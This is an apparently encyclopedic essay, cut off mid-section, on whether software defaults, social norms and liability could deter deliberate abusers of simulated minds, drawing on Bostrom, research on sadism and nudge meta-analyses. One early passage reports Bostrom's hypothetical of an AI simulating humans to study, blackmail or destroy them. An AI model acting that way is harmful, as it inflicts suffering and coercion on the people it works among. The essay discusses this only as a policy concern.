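# Whether defaults, norms and liability can deter deliberate abusers of simulated minds

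## Simulated minds and the measures proposed to protect them

A simulated mind is a mind that runs as a computation. The usual example is an emulation, made by scanning a human or animal brain in fine detail and running software whose parts interact as the brain's cells did. An artificial intelligence with a quite different design might also qualify. As far as anyone knows, no simulated mind exists today, so every claim about how people would treat one is conditional. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) say only that it is "not obvious" whether present AI systems are conscious to any degree.

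If simulated minds existed and could suffer, the operator, meaning the person or organisation that controls the hardware, could make them suffer. Some proposed protections would try to influence the operator's conduct through safe default settings in the software, social disapproval or the prospect of a lawsuit. A more intrusive protection would have someone inspect the operator's machines. It is unclear whether the milder measures would be enough, because a few operators might want a mind to suffer.

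### The assumption that minds can run on computers

The whole subject depends on a thesis that philosophers call substrate-independence. As Bostrom (2003) states it in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, mental states can arise in many kinds of physical material, so a system that carries out the right computations can have conscious experiences, whether it is made of nerve cells or silicon chips. He assumes the thesis but concedes that it is "not entirely uncontroversial".

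He needs only a weak version of the thesis, in which a computer would have experiences if it reproduced the brain's computations in fine enough detail, for example at the level of single synapses (the junctions between nerve cells). He does not claim that the thesis is necessarily true, or that any program able to pass for a human in conversation would be conscious. On this view, neurotransmitters and growth factors matter only through their influence on the computation, so an emulation would have to reproduce that influence but would not have to contain the chemicals. Bostrom and Shulman go further and list the thesis as true, along with the claim that a sufficiently faithful emulation of a human brain would be conscious, though they present their whole list of propositions as tentative.

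The main doubt is whether simulating a conscious being produces one. *Simulation hypothesis and substrate-independence of mental states* argues that it need not, because a simulation only lets an observer follow how a system develops. If that is true of every program, nobody can wrong a mind by running a program.

The assumption does not require a large or public computer. Bostrom gives two estimates of the processing power needed to match a human brain. One scales up from a piece of the retina whose function engineers have already replicated, and comes to about 10¹⁴ operations per second. The other starts from the number of synapses and how often they fire, and comes to between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁷. The true figure could be higher if the inner workings of each synapse matter. For comparison, he cites the engineer Eric Drexler's design for a computer the size of a sugar cube, excluding cooling and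 power supply, that would carry out 10²¹ instructions per second. If these figures are right, one such cube could run between ten thousand and ten million human minds at normal speed. Nobody has built the cube, and Bostrom uses it to show what known physics permits. But a private person could run a human mind at home on hardware that came anywhere near this design.

### Mind crime

The term "mind crime" comes from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), where a machine commits the crime. *Superintelligence 12*, an online reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, gives the example of an AI that internally simulates humans to learn about human psychology and then quickly destroys them. The AI might also simulate humans for blackmail, or to make people outside the simulation unsure whether they are simulated too.

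In its wide sense, mind crime is wrongdoing against minds inside a computation, whether a human or an AI commits it. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) defines it in terms of computations that are morally problematic in themselves, whatever their effect on the outside world, as when they contain sentient minds that somebody mistreats. Nathan Rourke's book *Mind Crime* (2025) explicitly covers human abusers. According to a review by Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics-teaching project at the University of Texas, Rourke asks readers to imagine a sadist who can create digital minds, copy them millions of times and torment them as he likes.

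Mind crime requires a victim, namely the mind that is running, unlike Orwell's similar-sounding "thoughtcrime", the offence of holding a forbidden belief. A person who daydreams about torture, writes a novel about it, or torments a video game character that feels nothing has committed no mind crime. Bostrom and Shulman make much the same distinction. They would let a contented digital actor play a character in agony, as human actors do, and would probably accept a system that imitates suffering without any capacity for it, though they note that some people might still object on grounds of dignity or symbolism.

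A sufficiently powerful AI might think about a suffering person in such detail that the thought itself amounted to a suffering person. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that society might have to limit such AIs' freedom of thought. Human imagination is presumably far too coarse to create a person this way, so a law against mind crime by human operators could restrict what they run on their computers without restricting what they think.

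The harm of mind crime stays inside the computation, so people outside may never feel it. One reader made a related point in the discussion under *Superintelligence 12*, that mind crime does not stop actual humans from getting on with their lives and could easily happen twice. Burglary and fraud leave people with a grievance that they take to the police, whereas mind crime might leave nobody with a grievance except the simulated victim.

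The worry is older than the AI systems now in use. In his 2003 paper, Bostrom considered whether advanced civilisations might all come to regard simulations of their ancestors as immoral because the people inside suffer. He thought moral agreement alone would not keep every individual from running one, and mentioned reliably enforced laws as another possible restraint. In 2011 a contributor to an online rationality forum asked, in effect, whether a society that made it easy to copy a mind into a computer could ever be secure enough to keep others from torturing the copies. A later contributor to an effective altruism forum called for protecting digital minds from torture and asked how a government could enforce such protection on private citizens' computers. By then the concern had also reached academic work on policy. In a paper first drafted in 2016, Bostrom and colleagues list preventing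 mind crime among the aims governments should have for advanced AI.

### The private operator

In one imagined case, a man keeps a powerful computer in a spare room. He has a mind file, the stored data from which anyone with suitable hardware can start or copy a simulated mind. The file came from the brain scan of a woman who agreed to be scanned for medical research. Somebody leaked it, and he downloaded it. He disconnects the computer from the network and starts the file, and a mind wakes up that remembers being that woman. He makes it suffer because he enjoys it. At the end of the evening he deletes the running copy but keeps the file, and the next night he starts again from the same point.

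Very little of this would be visible from outside the room. The woman goes to work as usual, so nobody reports her missing. There is no body, and the neighbours hear nothing unless he connects a speaker. Bostrom and colleagues give invisibility as one of their main reasons for taking mind crime seriously, since a digital mind may run deep inside a processor with no voice or face to arouse sympathy. Bostrom and Shulman point out that an operator could create, imprison, mistreat and kill such a mind entirely within one computer. They think it may need something like the services that protect children from abuse at home. The restarts make the abuse even harder to uncover, because each copy begins with the memories in the file and knows nothing of the copies before it. Even if one got a message out, it could report only what had happened since it woke.

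Leaking a digital mind is a wrong in its own right. In Bostrom and Shulman's comparison, pirating such software can amount to kidnapping, though unlike an ordinary kidnapper, the thief takes nothing away that the owner would miss.

Abusive treatment would clearly hurt an emulated human, but its effect on stranger minds could be uncertain. Bostrom and colleagues note that some digital minds might interpret stimuli so differently that treatment which would be cruel to an animal would not harm them. Others might have interests well beyond freedom from pain, such as survival, dignity or political participation. A well-meaning operator could harm such minds through ignorance. A deliberate abuser is not ignorant, and would presumably choose a mind whose pain he can recognise.

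### Defaults, norms, liability and inspection

A default is a protective setting that applies unless the operator changes it. The program that runs mind files might pause a mind when signs of severe distress passed a threshold, and let the mind pause itself. Before the man could begin, he would have to find these settings and switch them off, or get a version of the program without them.

A norm is a rule of conduct that people follow because others follow it and expect them to. People who run mind files as a hobby might consider it disgraceful to start one without the mind's consent, and shun anyone who did. Someone who did this would then lose his friends if they found out.

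Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. If someone abuses a simulated mind, a guardian acting for that mind might sue the abuser for damages, and so might the person whose scan was used. A legal system could have liability without criminal punishment, or criminal punishment without liability. In a criminal case, the state prosecutes the abuser and may imprison him, whether or not he pays anyone damages.

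Inspection means examining what a computer is running without any prior suspicion of its operator. It could be continuous, or happen at fixed intervals or at random. If the man's computer came up in a random draw, an inspector, human or automated, might find the mind while it was running. In a suspicion-based search, by contrast, the police get a warrant for his computer because an acquaintance has told them about something he said. The warrant affects only him, and only after evidence has turned up against him, while a programme of inspection also covers all his neighbours.

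These measures would probably work better together than apart. A norm against tampering makes a default harder to remove, since fewer people will write and share the tools for doing it. If a case reaches court, a default can help there too, because an operator who took steps to disable a distress threshold cannot easily claim that he forgot about it.

### Why people look for protection without inspection

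Inspection is the only one of the four measures that could uncover the man's victim without a tip-off or a mistake by him. The obvious objection is privacy. A personal computer holds letters, photographs, medical records and unfinished work, and an inspector looking for simulated minds may see all of it. Most of the computers inspected would belong to people who have done nothing wrong. The intrusion could go further if some simulated minds were living happily on the computer, because it would be their home and its data would include their thoughts.

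The other objection is that an authority able to inspect every private computer could also inspect those of its critics, and a system set up to find torture would be useful for many other purposes. Bostrom and Shulman, who want society to be able to monitor privately owned computers, say that rules such as minimum wage laws, gambling laws and drug prohibitions might come to apply inside computers once most people and most business are there. They give this as a reason governments will need access, but someone who fears concentrated power could take it as a warning about how widely that access might be used.

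Defaults, norms and liability avoid most of this, and they could plausibly prevent a great deal of suffering. Suppose an operator starts a mind in an empty virtual room, goes on holiday and forgets about it. An automatic pause would end the harm, and he would have no reason to disable the pause. Or suppose a company runs thousands of simulated workers and ignores their distress because checking on them costs money. If it expects to pay damages, checking on them becomes cheaper than ignoring them. In both cases the suffering is a by-product, and the operator gives up little or nothing by preventing it.

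Deliberate abusers are operators who make simulated minds suffer on purpose, whether for pleasure, from conviction or for gain. Complying with a default that protects the mind would mean giving up what they want, so they will put up with some inconvenience to get past it. Their friends' disapproval can hurt them only if the friends find out, and nobody will sue them over a mind that nobody else knows exists. Defaults work only if abusers leave them in place, while norms and liability depend on other people knowing about the abuse. Abusers who run simulated minds on their own computers have a good deal of control over both.

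Bostrom and colleagues expect that, if digital minds become inexpensive to produce, more agents will have the power to commit mind crime, the mistreatment of such minds. Most owners of powerful computers would presumably never think of doing so. The residue is the abuse that persists despite defaults, norms, liability and the threat of punishment. Its size depends first on how many people would want to abuse simulated minds.

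## Who would abuse simulated minds on purpose

Some operators would make a simulated mind suffer without noticing, and others would do so because they wanted it to suffer. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether they would use a free switch that removed the mind's suffering and changed nothing else. An operator's answer depends on what he gets from the suffering.

### Five kinds of operator

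A careless operator, like the one who went on holiday and forgot about his simulated mind, does not know that it is suffering. He would use the switch at once if he knew, so a warning on his screen may be enough to make him act.

An indifferent operator, like the company that ignored its simulated workers' distress, knows about the suffering but does not care. Such an operator would use the switch because it is free, but would not pay much for it.

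A sadistic operator would refuse the switch because it would take away the suffering he wants. Telling him that the mind is in pain won't deter him, because he already knows. He stops only if he loses the desire, cannot get hold of a mind, or comes to fear the consequences more than he enjoys the abuse.

An ideological operator would refuse as well, but he could give a reason. Suppose he believes that a certain war criminal died too comfortably, so he obtains the man's mind file and builds a hell for him. He may take no pleasure in it and may even regard it as a duty. He would stop if he changed his mind about what the man deserves, or about whether the mind in the computer is that man. If the scan dates from before the crimes, the copy doesn't remember committing them. Pointing this out has some chance of persuading him, though people seldom give up such convictions because of an argument.

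An instrumental operator uses suffering to get something else. He might threaten to torture a copy of someone's daughter unless her family pays, or he might charge customers to watch or direct the torture of a mind. He would accept a switch to faked suffering if the money kept coming, and he has some reason to fake it anyway if that is cheaper. He stops when nobody pays. Families could in principle agree never to pay, but an operator who sells cruelty stays in business as long as he has enough customers who are sadistic or ideological themselves.

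The deliberate abusers are the sadistic, ideological and instrumental operators, and one person could easily fit more than one of these categories. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, cite research linking sadism and related traits to political extremism and support for extremist violence. Some people who built simulated hells for the guilty might therefore have wanted to hurt someone before they decided who deserved it.

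Althaus and Baumann also think that people with such traits are probably less opposed than others to making threats. They cite, among other evidence, a sample of criminal offenders in which antisocial personality disorder was more than ten times as common as in a comparison group. Of these offenders, 45% had been convicted of robbery or extortion. This is weak evidence about extortionists in particular, because they aren't counted separately from robbers, and because clinicians diagnose the disorder partly from a history of breaking the law.

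### What counts as sadism

*Sadism and s-risks from first principles*, an essay drafted in 2024, defines sadism as an intrinsic preference for more suffering, either in general or in a particular context. A sadist in this sense wants the suffering for its own sake, unlike an extortionist who would be just as happy with a convincing fake.

The definition does not require the sadist to enjoy anything, though psychologists usually do. The review *Sadism and Personality Disorders* (Lobbestael, Slaoui and Gollwitzer, 2023) defines sadism as the pleasure that can come from another person's physical or emotional suffering. It calls sadism direct when the sadist causes the suffering and vicarious when he only watches.

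Psychopathy is a different trait, which Althaus and Baumann describe in terms of boldness, callousness, impulsiveness, antisocial behaviour and a lack of empathy and guilt. A psychopath is not put off by a victim's pain, but he may not be drawn to it either. If he could make the same money from a contented mind with less trouble, he might well choose that. Of the five kinds, a psychopath who is not sadistic would be an indifferent or an instrumental operator.

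Spite is a wish to frustrate what others want. A purely spiteful operator could get satisfaction from wrecking the plans of a system that had goals but no feelings, whereas a sadist would find nothing to enjoy. The two motives often go together, since most people who thwart someone out of spite also want to see the reaction. *Sadism and s-risks from first principles* lists some signs of sadism without spite, such as hurting people who consent to it and insisting on seeing the suffering or otherwise being certain that it took place. The essay distinguishes the two motives partly because spite can be useful, as people known to hit back are harder to bully.

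The wish to see wrongdoers suffer is harder to classify. The essay counts it as sadism that depends on a belief that the suffering is deserved, so a man who builds a hell for a war criminal is still a sadist. But the essay also allows that this condition may matter in practice. With simulated minds it does, because the wish can disappear when the belief behind it changes. It is therefore useful to call an operator ideological if he wants suffering only for those he thinks deserve it, and sadistic if he wants it regardless of what the victim has done.

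These distinctions are clearer in theory than in questionnaire scores. According to Lobbestael and colleagues, meta-analyses put the correlation between self-reported sadism and psychopathy at 0.58, where 1 would mean the two scores always rise and fall together. Blötner and Mokros (2023), in *The next distinction without a difference*, questioned whether the two sets of scales measure different things, and a follow-up in 2024 again found them redundant. *A multi study investigation assessing the potential redundancy* (2024) disputes this on the ground that sadism and psychopathy relate differently to many other traits.

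The dispute affects any estimate of how many sadistic operators there would be. If the questionnaires cannot separate people who want a mind to suffer from people who don't care whether it does, then a cheap alternative that feels no pain would satisfy some of the high scorers.

### Experiments on everyday sadism

Psychologists long studied sadism mainly in sexual offenders and other criminals. Buckels, Jones and Paulhus (2013), in *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism*, looked for it in psychology students, using two tasks that let them be cruel without seriously harming anyone.

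In the first experiment, 71 students chose one of four unpleasant jobs: killing bugs, helping the experimenter kill bugs, cleaning dirty toilets, or enduring ice water. Nineteen chose to kill and another nineteen chose to help. Those who chose to kill received a modified coffee grinder and three live pill bugs in cups labelled Muffin, Ike and Tootsie. They had to drop each bug into the grinder, force down the lid and grind. It made a crunching noise, but a hidden barrier kept the bugs away from the blades.

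The killers had the highest average scores on a sadism questionnaire with items such as "Hurting people is exciting". A student who scored one standard deviation higher had about twice the odds of choosing to kill, after the researchers adjusted for gender, fear of bugs and three other "dark" traits (psychopathy, narcissism and a manipulative disposition called Machiavellianism). This result is fragile. Its p-value was .036, meaning that if there were no real link, chance would produce one at least this strong about 4 times in 100. When the researchers adjusted only for the three other dark traits, the p-value rose to .10, which psychologists do not normally accept as evidence of a link.

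The findings on pleasure were firmer. Among students with high sadism scores, those who had killed bugs reported considerably more pleasure afterwards than those who had chosen another job. Among students with low scores, killing made no difference. But the students picked their own jobs, so the killing may not have caused the pleasure. More than half of the sample chose to kill bugs or help kill them, but the researchers had deliberately left out pleasant options because nearly everyone would have taken them.

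In the second experiment, another 71 students each raced an unseen human opponent to press a button, and the winner could blast the loser with white noise at a level from 0 to 10. The opponent was fictitious and always chose 0, so the students had nothing to retaliate for. Thirty-two students could deliver their blasts immediately. Before each blast, the other 39 had to count how often a certain letter appeared in two or three paragraphs of nonsense text.

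When blasting took no effort, students high in sadism and students high in psychopathy both sent stronger blasts. Those high in sadism also tended to raise the level after learning that the opponent would not fight back, which is discouraging because simulated minds would be unable to fight back. When blasting took work, sadism was the only one of the four dark traits that predicted who would do it. This result bears most obviously on operators, because a deliberate abuser may have to work to get around a safeguard. It is also the weakest of the main results. The simple correlation was 0.40, but sadism's effect had a p-value of .08 after adjustment for the other traits. Counting letters for a few minutes to send someone an unpleasant noise is also much less serious than torture.

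In *Sadism and Aggressive Behavior*, Chester, DeWall and Enjaian (2019) later found the same general pattern with more people, across eight studies with 2,255 participants in total. Sadism predicted aggression against both innocent targets and people who had provoked the participant, even after controlling for impulsivity, general aggressiveness and other dark traits. Participants high in sadism felt better while being aggressive, and this explained much of the link between sadism and aggression.

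In *Those who (enjoy to) hurt* (2024), Lobbestael, Wolf and colleagues again used the bug grinder and the noise blasts, this time with 120 people in Maastricht, most of them students. According to PsyPost's *New psychology study shows how a dark trait predicts a disturbing kind of pleasure*, 11% reported more pleasure after grinding bugs and 20% after blasting someone with noise. Coldheartedness, a component of psychopathy, predicted how much people enjoyed the grinding, but not how many bugs they ground.

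A review by Lobbestael and colleagues reports that around 7% of people in student samples admit to mild sadism, and that an estimated 2 to 5% of people get sexual gratification from inflicting pain. The true figures may be higher, since few people like to admit such things. But people who score high on sadism do not always behave sadistically when researchers give them the chance. Althaus and Baumann point out that slight sadistic tendencies are common, as when people enjoy the minor misfortunes of a politician they dislike, while only a few people would enjoy watching torture. The experiments support the claim that some ordinary people enjoy causing harm and will go to a little trouble to do it, but we cannot use them or the survey figures to estimate how many would torture a simulated human mind at home.

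### People who torture game characters

Players of computer games burn, starve and wall in their characters, sometimes in inventive ways. If behaviour towards game characters predicted behaviour towards simulated minds, there could be a great many deliberate abusers.

For many of these players the prediction is probably wrong. They can laugh at a burning character because they are sure it feels nothing. If somebody proved that it could feel the fire, they would be horrified and stop. At worst they are careless operators. An observer watching them play could not tell them from a sadist playing the same game, but the same proof might make the sadist more interested, because the game would now have a real victim.

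There is some evidence that sadists like violent games in particular. Greitemeyer, Weiß and Heuberger (2018), in *Are everyday sadists specifically attracted to violent video games*, showed 242 people trailers for three games: a brutal fighting game, a shooting game that uses ink instead of bullets, and a simulation of everyday life. Everyday sadism correlated with liking the fighting game (0.34) but not with liking the other two. Still, that correlation accounts for only about 12% of the differences in how much people liked the fighting game. The study also tested the appeal of fighting, and cruelty to a helpless character may attract different people.

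Chester and colleagues found that sadistic participants' pleasure in aggression depended on believing that the target had suffered from it. If the same is true with simulated minds, good evidence that they are sentient would stop most players from enjoying the abuse, but would make it enjoyable for a few sadistic players.

The sadist's belief that the victim is hurt matters here, whether or not it is true. The Wright Initiative's *Someone who enjoys hurting others* reproduces a statement about the research which suggests that violence might be reduced by making sadists less aware that their victims are hurt, though it calls the idea counter-intuitive. This could easily backfire with simulated minds, because a public assurance that they feel nothing might spoil the sadist's pleasure but would also take away everyone else's reason to be careful.

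A more promising variant would be to let sadists torment programs that act out suffering convincingly but feel none. A sadist who insists on being certain that his victim suffers would not settle for something he knew to be an act, so this might work only if it deceived him. It might also strengthen the desire it was meant to satisfy. Greitemeyer and colleagues cite an earlier study that followed people over time, in which sadistic people went on to play more violent games and playing violent games also increased sadistic tendencies.

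Some players would fit neither description. Proof of sentience would probably be a contested scientific argument, and a player who enjoyed his game would have a motive to side with the doubters. He would not be a sadist, since he would sincerely think that nobody was being hurt, but the simulated mind would be no better off. To stop him, somebody would have to convince him that the mind was sentient or give him another reason to quit.

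### Whether the minority is a fixed group

Althaus and Baumann describe malevolent traits, including sadism, as fairly stable over a lifetime and partly genetic, and they know of no established treatment. This gives some support to the idea that deliberate abusers are a fixed group, in which case the task would be to prevent that group from getting simulated minds. But Althaus and Baumann also think these traits lie on a continuum, so no sharp line separates people who have them from people who don't, and circumstances may decide what someone in the middle does.

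One such circumstance is boredom. *On the Relation of Boredom and Sadistic Aggression*, by Pfattheicher, Lazarevic and colleagues, reports nine studies that found a link between boredom and sadism. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes one of the experiments. Each of 129 people handed in their phone and sat in a cubicle with a modified coffee grinder and three maggots that had been given names. They watched either 20 minutes of a waterfall or a documentary about the Alps, and were free to shred the maggots as they watched. Southern Star, an Irish newspaper, reports that 13 people tried to, 12 of them while watching the waterfall. The grinder was again a fake.

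Pfattheicher and colleagues found that when people had nothing else to do, boredom increased sadistic behaviour even in those with low sadism scores. This suggests that abusers of simulated minds would not be a fixed group, but the evidence may be weak because someone who owns a computer able to run a mind has plenty of other things to do with it.

Practice may also matter. Lobbestael and colleagues review an experiment in which people first ground either one bug or five on instruction, and those who had ground more felt better about it afterwards. But the good feeling may not last. Chester and colleagues found that sadistic people's mood worsened after they were aggressive, and Chester suggests that they might respond by looking for another victim, much as an alcoholic treats a hangover with another drink. An operator who has kept the mind file can have another victim within seconds.

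In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković argues more broadly against treating dangerous people as a fixed group. He discusses what Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He compares them to the richest 1% of people, a group that always exists but whose members change from year to year. He argues that it is useful to ask what experiences lead someone to join.

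Ćirković's own answer is totalitarianism, by which he means both repressive regimes and the ideologies behind them. He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a young astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during the Cultural Revolution. She comes to despise humanity, and when an alien civilisation makes contact, she invites it to invade. Ćirković fears a vicious circle in which governments expand surveillance to catch such people, society becomes more totalitarian, and this radicalises more people. He recommends resisting totalitarian movements and trying to deradicalise those already affected, but does not claim that this would reduce their number to zero.

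The argument rests on a novel and on scholarship about life under totalitarian rule, and Ćirković does not say how many people such experiences have radicalised. Applied to simulated minds, it fits ideological operators best. Someone whose family had suffered under a regime might well want a hell for its officials, and fewer atrocities would mean fewer such people. The number of instrumental operators would presumably rise and fall with the money to be made.

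It is less clear how social conditions could affect sadists. If sadism is as stable a trait as Althaus and Baumann think, conditions may affect how many sadists act on it more than how many sadists there are. The vicious circle is also harder to imagine with sadists, because a man who resents having his computer inspected is angry at the inspectors, and it is not obvious why he would take that out on a simulated mind.

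### Whether publicity recruits abusers

Discussing deliberate abuse of simulated minds might increase the number of people who would commit it. *Sadism and s-risks from first principles* calls this the saliency hazard. The essay is about people creating suffering on an astronomical scale out of sadism, which it considers very unlikely by default. When the starting probability is that low, research and warnings may do more to spread the idea than to prevent the suffering.

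The same could happen on a small, private scale. Any reader with sadistic inclinations who saw a newspaper report about a tortured emulation would learn that such a thing was possible, and perhaps that the culprit had gone unnoticed for years. But the essay allows that publicity might also persuade people that sadism is horrible and lead some of those with sadistic tendencies to overcome them. It has no data on which effect is larger. It proposes studying what happened to sadism and similar traits in the past once they became widely known, and running surveys and experiments.

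Until somebody does that work, it seems sensible to worry more about publicising methods of abuse than about telling people that the abuse is wrong. An article explaining how to switch off the program's distress alarm could teach a sadist a lot, whereas he learns little from hearing that torturing a simulated mind is cruel. Complete silence would also do harm, because careless operators can only stop once somebody has told them that the minds on their computers may be able to suffer.

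## How far defaults and norms reach

If the program that runs a mind file paused every mind in severe distress by default, most operators would probably never change that setting. People tend to keep defaults, and psychologists and economists have studied this habit for decades in choices such as pensions, insurance and organ donation. Their findings give some idea of whom a protective default would stop.

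### Why people keep a default

Organ donor rates are in the high nineties in countries where everyone is a donor unless they object, and far lower where people have to sign up. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) draws on earlier work to give three explanations for such differences. Keeping the default takes less effort than changing it. People also take the default as an implied recommendation from whoever set it. And they feel that they already have the default option, so they judge the alternatives by what they would lose by switching.

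All three would work on a careless operator. He has never thought about distress thresholds, assumes the developers had a reason for including one, and would have to find the menu to turn it off.

The developers' endorsement of a default doesn't sway a deliberate abuser, because he already knows they would disapprove of his plans. A default such as a distress alarm might even help a sadist, who wants to be certain that his victim suffers. The default also has little influence as a reference point, since he got the mind file for a particular use and compares everything with that. Only the effort of changing the default might still deter him.

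An operator will switch off a default when doing so is worth more to him than avoiding the work it takes. Suppose an abuser would pay €20 for an evening without the safeguard, and €500 to avoid the tedious job of removing it. If one removal lasts for good, he breaks even after 25 evenings. If the safeguard came back every time he started a mind, and he had to repeat the whole job, he would never bother. But he owns the computer and could write a script to remove the safeguard each time, so he would only have to do the work once.

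An abuser may not have to remove the safeguard himself. Once another abuser has removed it and posted the altered program online, everyone else only needs to find and download it. A default that stops most amateurs on the day of its release could therefore be nearly useless a month later.

Making a default harder to change still does some good, because it stops anyone who doesn't want to abuse a mind enough to make the extra effort. A bored operator with a passing cruel impulse may give up when he meets a settings menu and a warning. The people who remain are those who want it most, and the noise-blast experiment gave weak evidence that sadists are unusually willing to make an effort.

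### How large the effect is

Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 sets of results, covering 73,675 participants, that compared people who had to opt in to something with people who had to opt out of it. The average effect size (d), which is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, was 0.68. An effect of that size would put the average person in the opt-out group above about three quarters of the opt-in group. In the studies with a yes-or-no choice, making "yes" the default raised its share by an average of 27 percentage points.

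The results varied widely. Defaults clearly worked in 46 of the 58 cases, made no clear difference in ten and backfired in two. They worked better for consumer purchases and worse for environmental choices. They also worked better when the study's design made the default look like a recommendation or the status quo.

Effort made no measurable difference, although it is the only one of the three that seems likely to hold back a deliberate abuser. Jachimowicz and colleagues warn against reading much into this result. They had two coders estimate how hard it was to opt out in each study, and hardly any study made it really hard. Governments sometimes make it hard. Chileans could once opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, but the state later began to demand a notarised statement instead. None of the pooled studies tested a change like that, so we cannot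 infer from them how many abusers a really laborious safeguard would stop.

They also don't test what happens when someone badly wants the other option. Jachimowicz and colleagues suspect that defaults have less influence on people with strong preferences, and think this could explain the poor results with environmental choices, but they had no data on how strongly participants felt. White (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, found that defaults had little or no effect when people took longer to decide. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a review of research on self-regulation, cites a finding that nudges work only toward options that people already want. A man who has bought a powerful computer and tracked down a stolen brain scan has had plenty of time to decide, and he wants the option that the default blocks.

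Some researchers doubt that defaults do much even for people without strong preferences. A default is a kind of nudge, which is a change in how a choice is presented that leaves every option open. In *The effectiveness of nudging*, Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021) combined more than 200 studies of nudges and reported an average effect of 0.45, which they later corrected to 0.43. In the original version, defaults had the largest effect of nine techniques, at 0.62. They also found signs of publication bias, which arises when successful studies are more likely to be published than unsuccessful ones. They called the bias moderate and kept their conclusion.

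Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, called the publication bias severe. When they reanalysed the same data by averaging over several models of publication bias, the overall effect fell from 0.43 to 0.04. They found good evidence that nudges that only give people information, such as labels, have no average effect. Defaults, which they did not estimate separately, belong to the group of nudges that change the structure of a choice. The result for that group was undecided, with an estimate of 0.12 and a plausible range from 0 to 0.43. When they used only the most precise estimate from each study, the group's estimate rose to 0.23, and the data favoured some effect over none by about three to one.

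Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, also estimated an average effect close to zero, though they treat defaults as an exception. Other behavior change interventions have the same problem. Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues (2025), in *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions*, combined 269 meta-analyses on health, finance and sustainability. Adjusting for publication bias reduced the average effect from 0.173 to 0.063.

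The latest contribution, Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026), defends at least some nudges. It points out that 91% of the published estimates are positive. Both critical reanalyses assume that the true effects form a symmetrical bell curve. A bell curve centred near zero needs a large negative half, so these models imply that many negative results went unpublished. That may be true, but the published record would look the same if most nudges did almost nothing and a few did a great deal, and the data cannot show which explanation is right. When Replication Index looked only at effects in the intended direction, the average was 0.37, with a range from 0.14 to 0.60. This supports the modest claim that some nudges work, but leaving out the failures raises the average, so the figure doesn't settle how well an untried default would do.

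On this evidence, nobody designing safeguards for simulated minds should assume that a default will shift behaviour by 27 percentage points. Still, the studies may understate how much a default affects the most careless operators. The participants were presented with a choice, but an operator who goes on holiday never looks at the settings, so a default pause would work on him whatever the true value of d. The dispute matters more for indifferent operators, who do look and have a mild reason to switch the pause off. It has little bearing on deliberate abusers, because the pooled studies covered choices such as savings plans and electricity tariffs, where few people strongly want to avoid the default.

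### Norms and what people expect of each other

A norm could discourage people from switching away from a default even where the software does not. In her influential account of norms, *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri argues that people prefer to follow a social norm if they hold two beliefs. They must expect enough other people to follow it, which she calls an empirical expectation. They must also believe that enough other people think they ought to follow it and may punish them if they don't, which she calls a normative expectation. If people lose either belief, they may no longer prefer to follow the norm, even though everybody still knows the rule.

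Suppose a newcomer joins a group of hobbyists who insist on a simulated mind's consent. He sees that the others always ask for proof of consent, and he hears how they talk about someone who didn't. He now expects the others to keep asking and to disapprove of him if he doesn't, so he complies, perhaps without any strong feelings about minds.

When an operator runs simulated minds privately at home, his friends won't find out what he does, and he can't see what they do. If he starts to suspect that many of them mistreat minds in private, he may decide that people don't mean the rule when they state it. Secrecy therefore weakens both his expectation that others follow the rule and his expectation that they think he should. It also makes these expectations fragile, since one well-publicised case could persuade many operators at once that everybody mistreats simulated minds.

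Some people would still follow the norm. Bicchieri allows that some comply without fear of punishment, because they accept that others are entitled to expect it of them. Other people have internalised the rule and would feel guilty about breaking it even alone in a locked room. Their preference no longer depends on what anyone else does or knows, and for Bicchieri a rule that someone follows unconditionally is closer to a moral norm than a social one. In the switching condition, this guilt counts against switching, and a script can't remove it as it can a safeguard in the software.

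The people most likely to want a mind to suffer are probably among the least likely to feel guilty about it, because sadism and psychopathy overlap. But the overlap is only partial, so some people with sadistic wishes presumably hold back because they would be ashamed. The ideological operator has a conscience too, but he may believe the suffering is right and might feel guilty about turning his simulated hell off.

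An operator can also change whose opinion he cares about. Bicchieri's expectations concern the people who matter to the person choosing, and an abuser whose friends would shun him can look for new ones online. In a group that admires inventive cruelty, like the networks of people who share videos of animal torture, both expectations reverse, because he sees other members abusing minds and believes they expect the same of him and will think less of him if he hesitates. Such a group would also share tools for removing safeguards. But to win its admiration, he has to show somebody what he has done, which creates witnesses.

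Experiments on norms mostly concern more ordinary conduct. Mertens and colleagues describe one in which more than 600,000 American households received regular letters comparing their energy use with that of similar neighbours. Consumption fell by 2% on average, about as much as it would after a brief 11 to 20% rise in the price of electricity. Similar messages about health have done worse. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging* found a small positive effect across 89 studies, but after adjustment for publication bias the effect disappeared and there was moderate evidence of no effect.

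These studies suggest that a government could not create a norm against abusing simulated minds just by announcing that most operators treat theirs well. They don't show that norms are weak, because they tested messages about norms, and a leaflet about what most people do has much less influence on someone than growing up among people who would be appalled if they broke the norm.

### Tests on people already looking for forbidden material

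Criminologists have run trials on people who resemble deliberate abusers much more than pension savers do. They built decoy websites for people looking for illicit sexual material and showed some of them warnings. Using real images of child abuse would have been illegal and unethical, so the best-known trial advertised "barely legal" pornography instead. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime-prevention programmes, explains the choice by citing research suggesting that such pornography can lead viewers to child abuse material.

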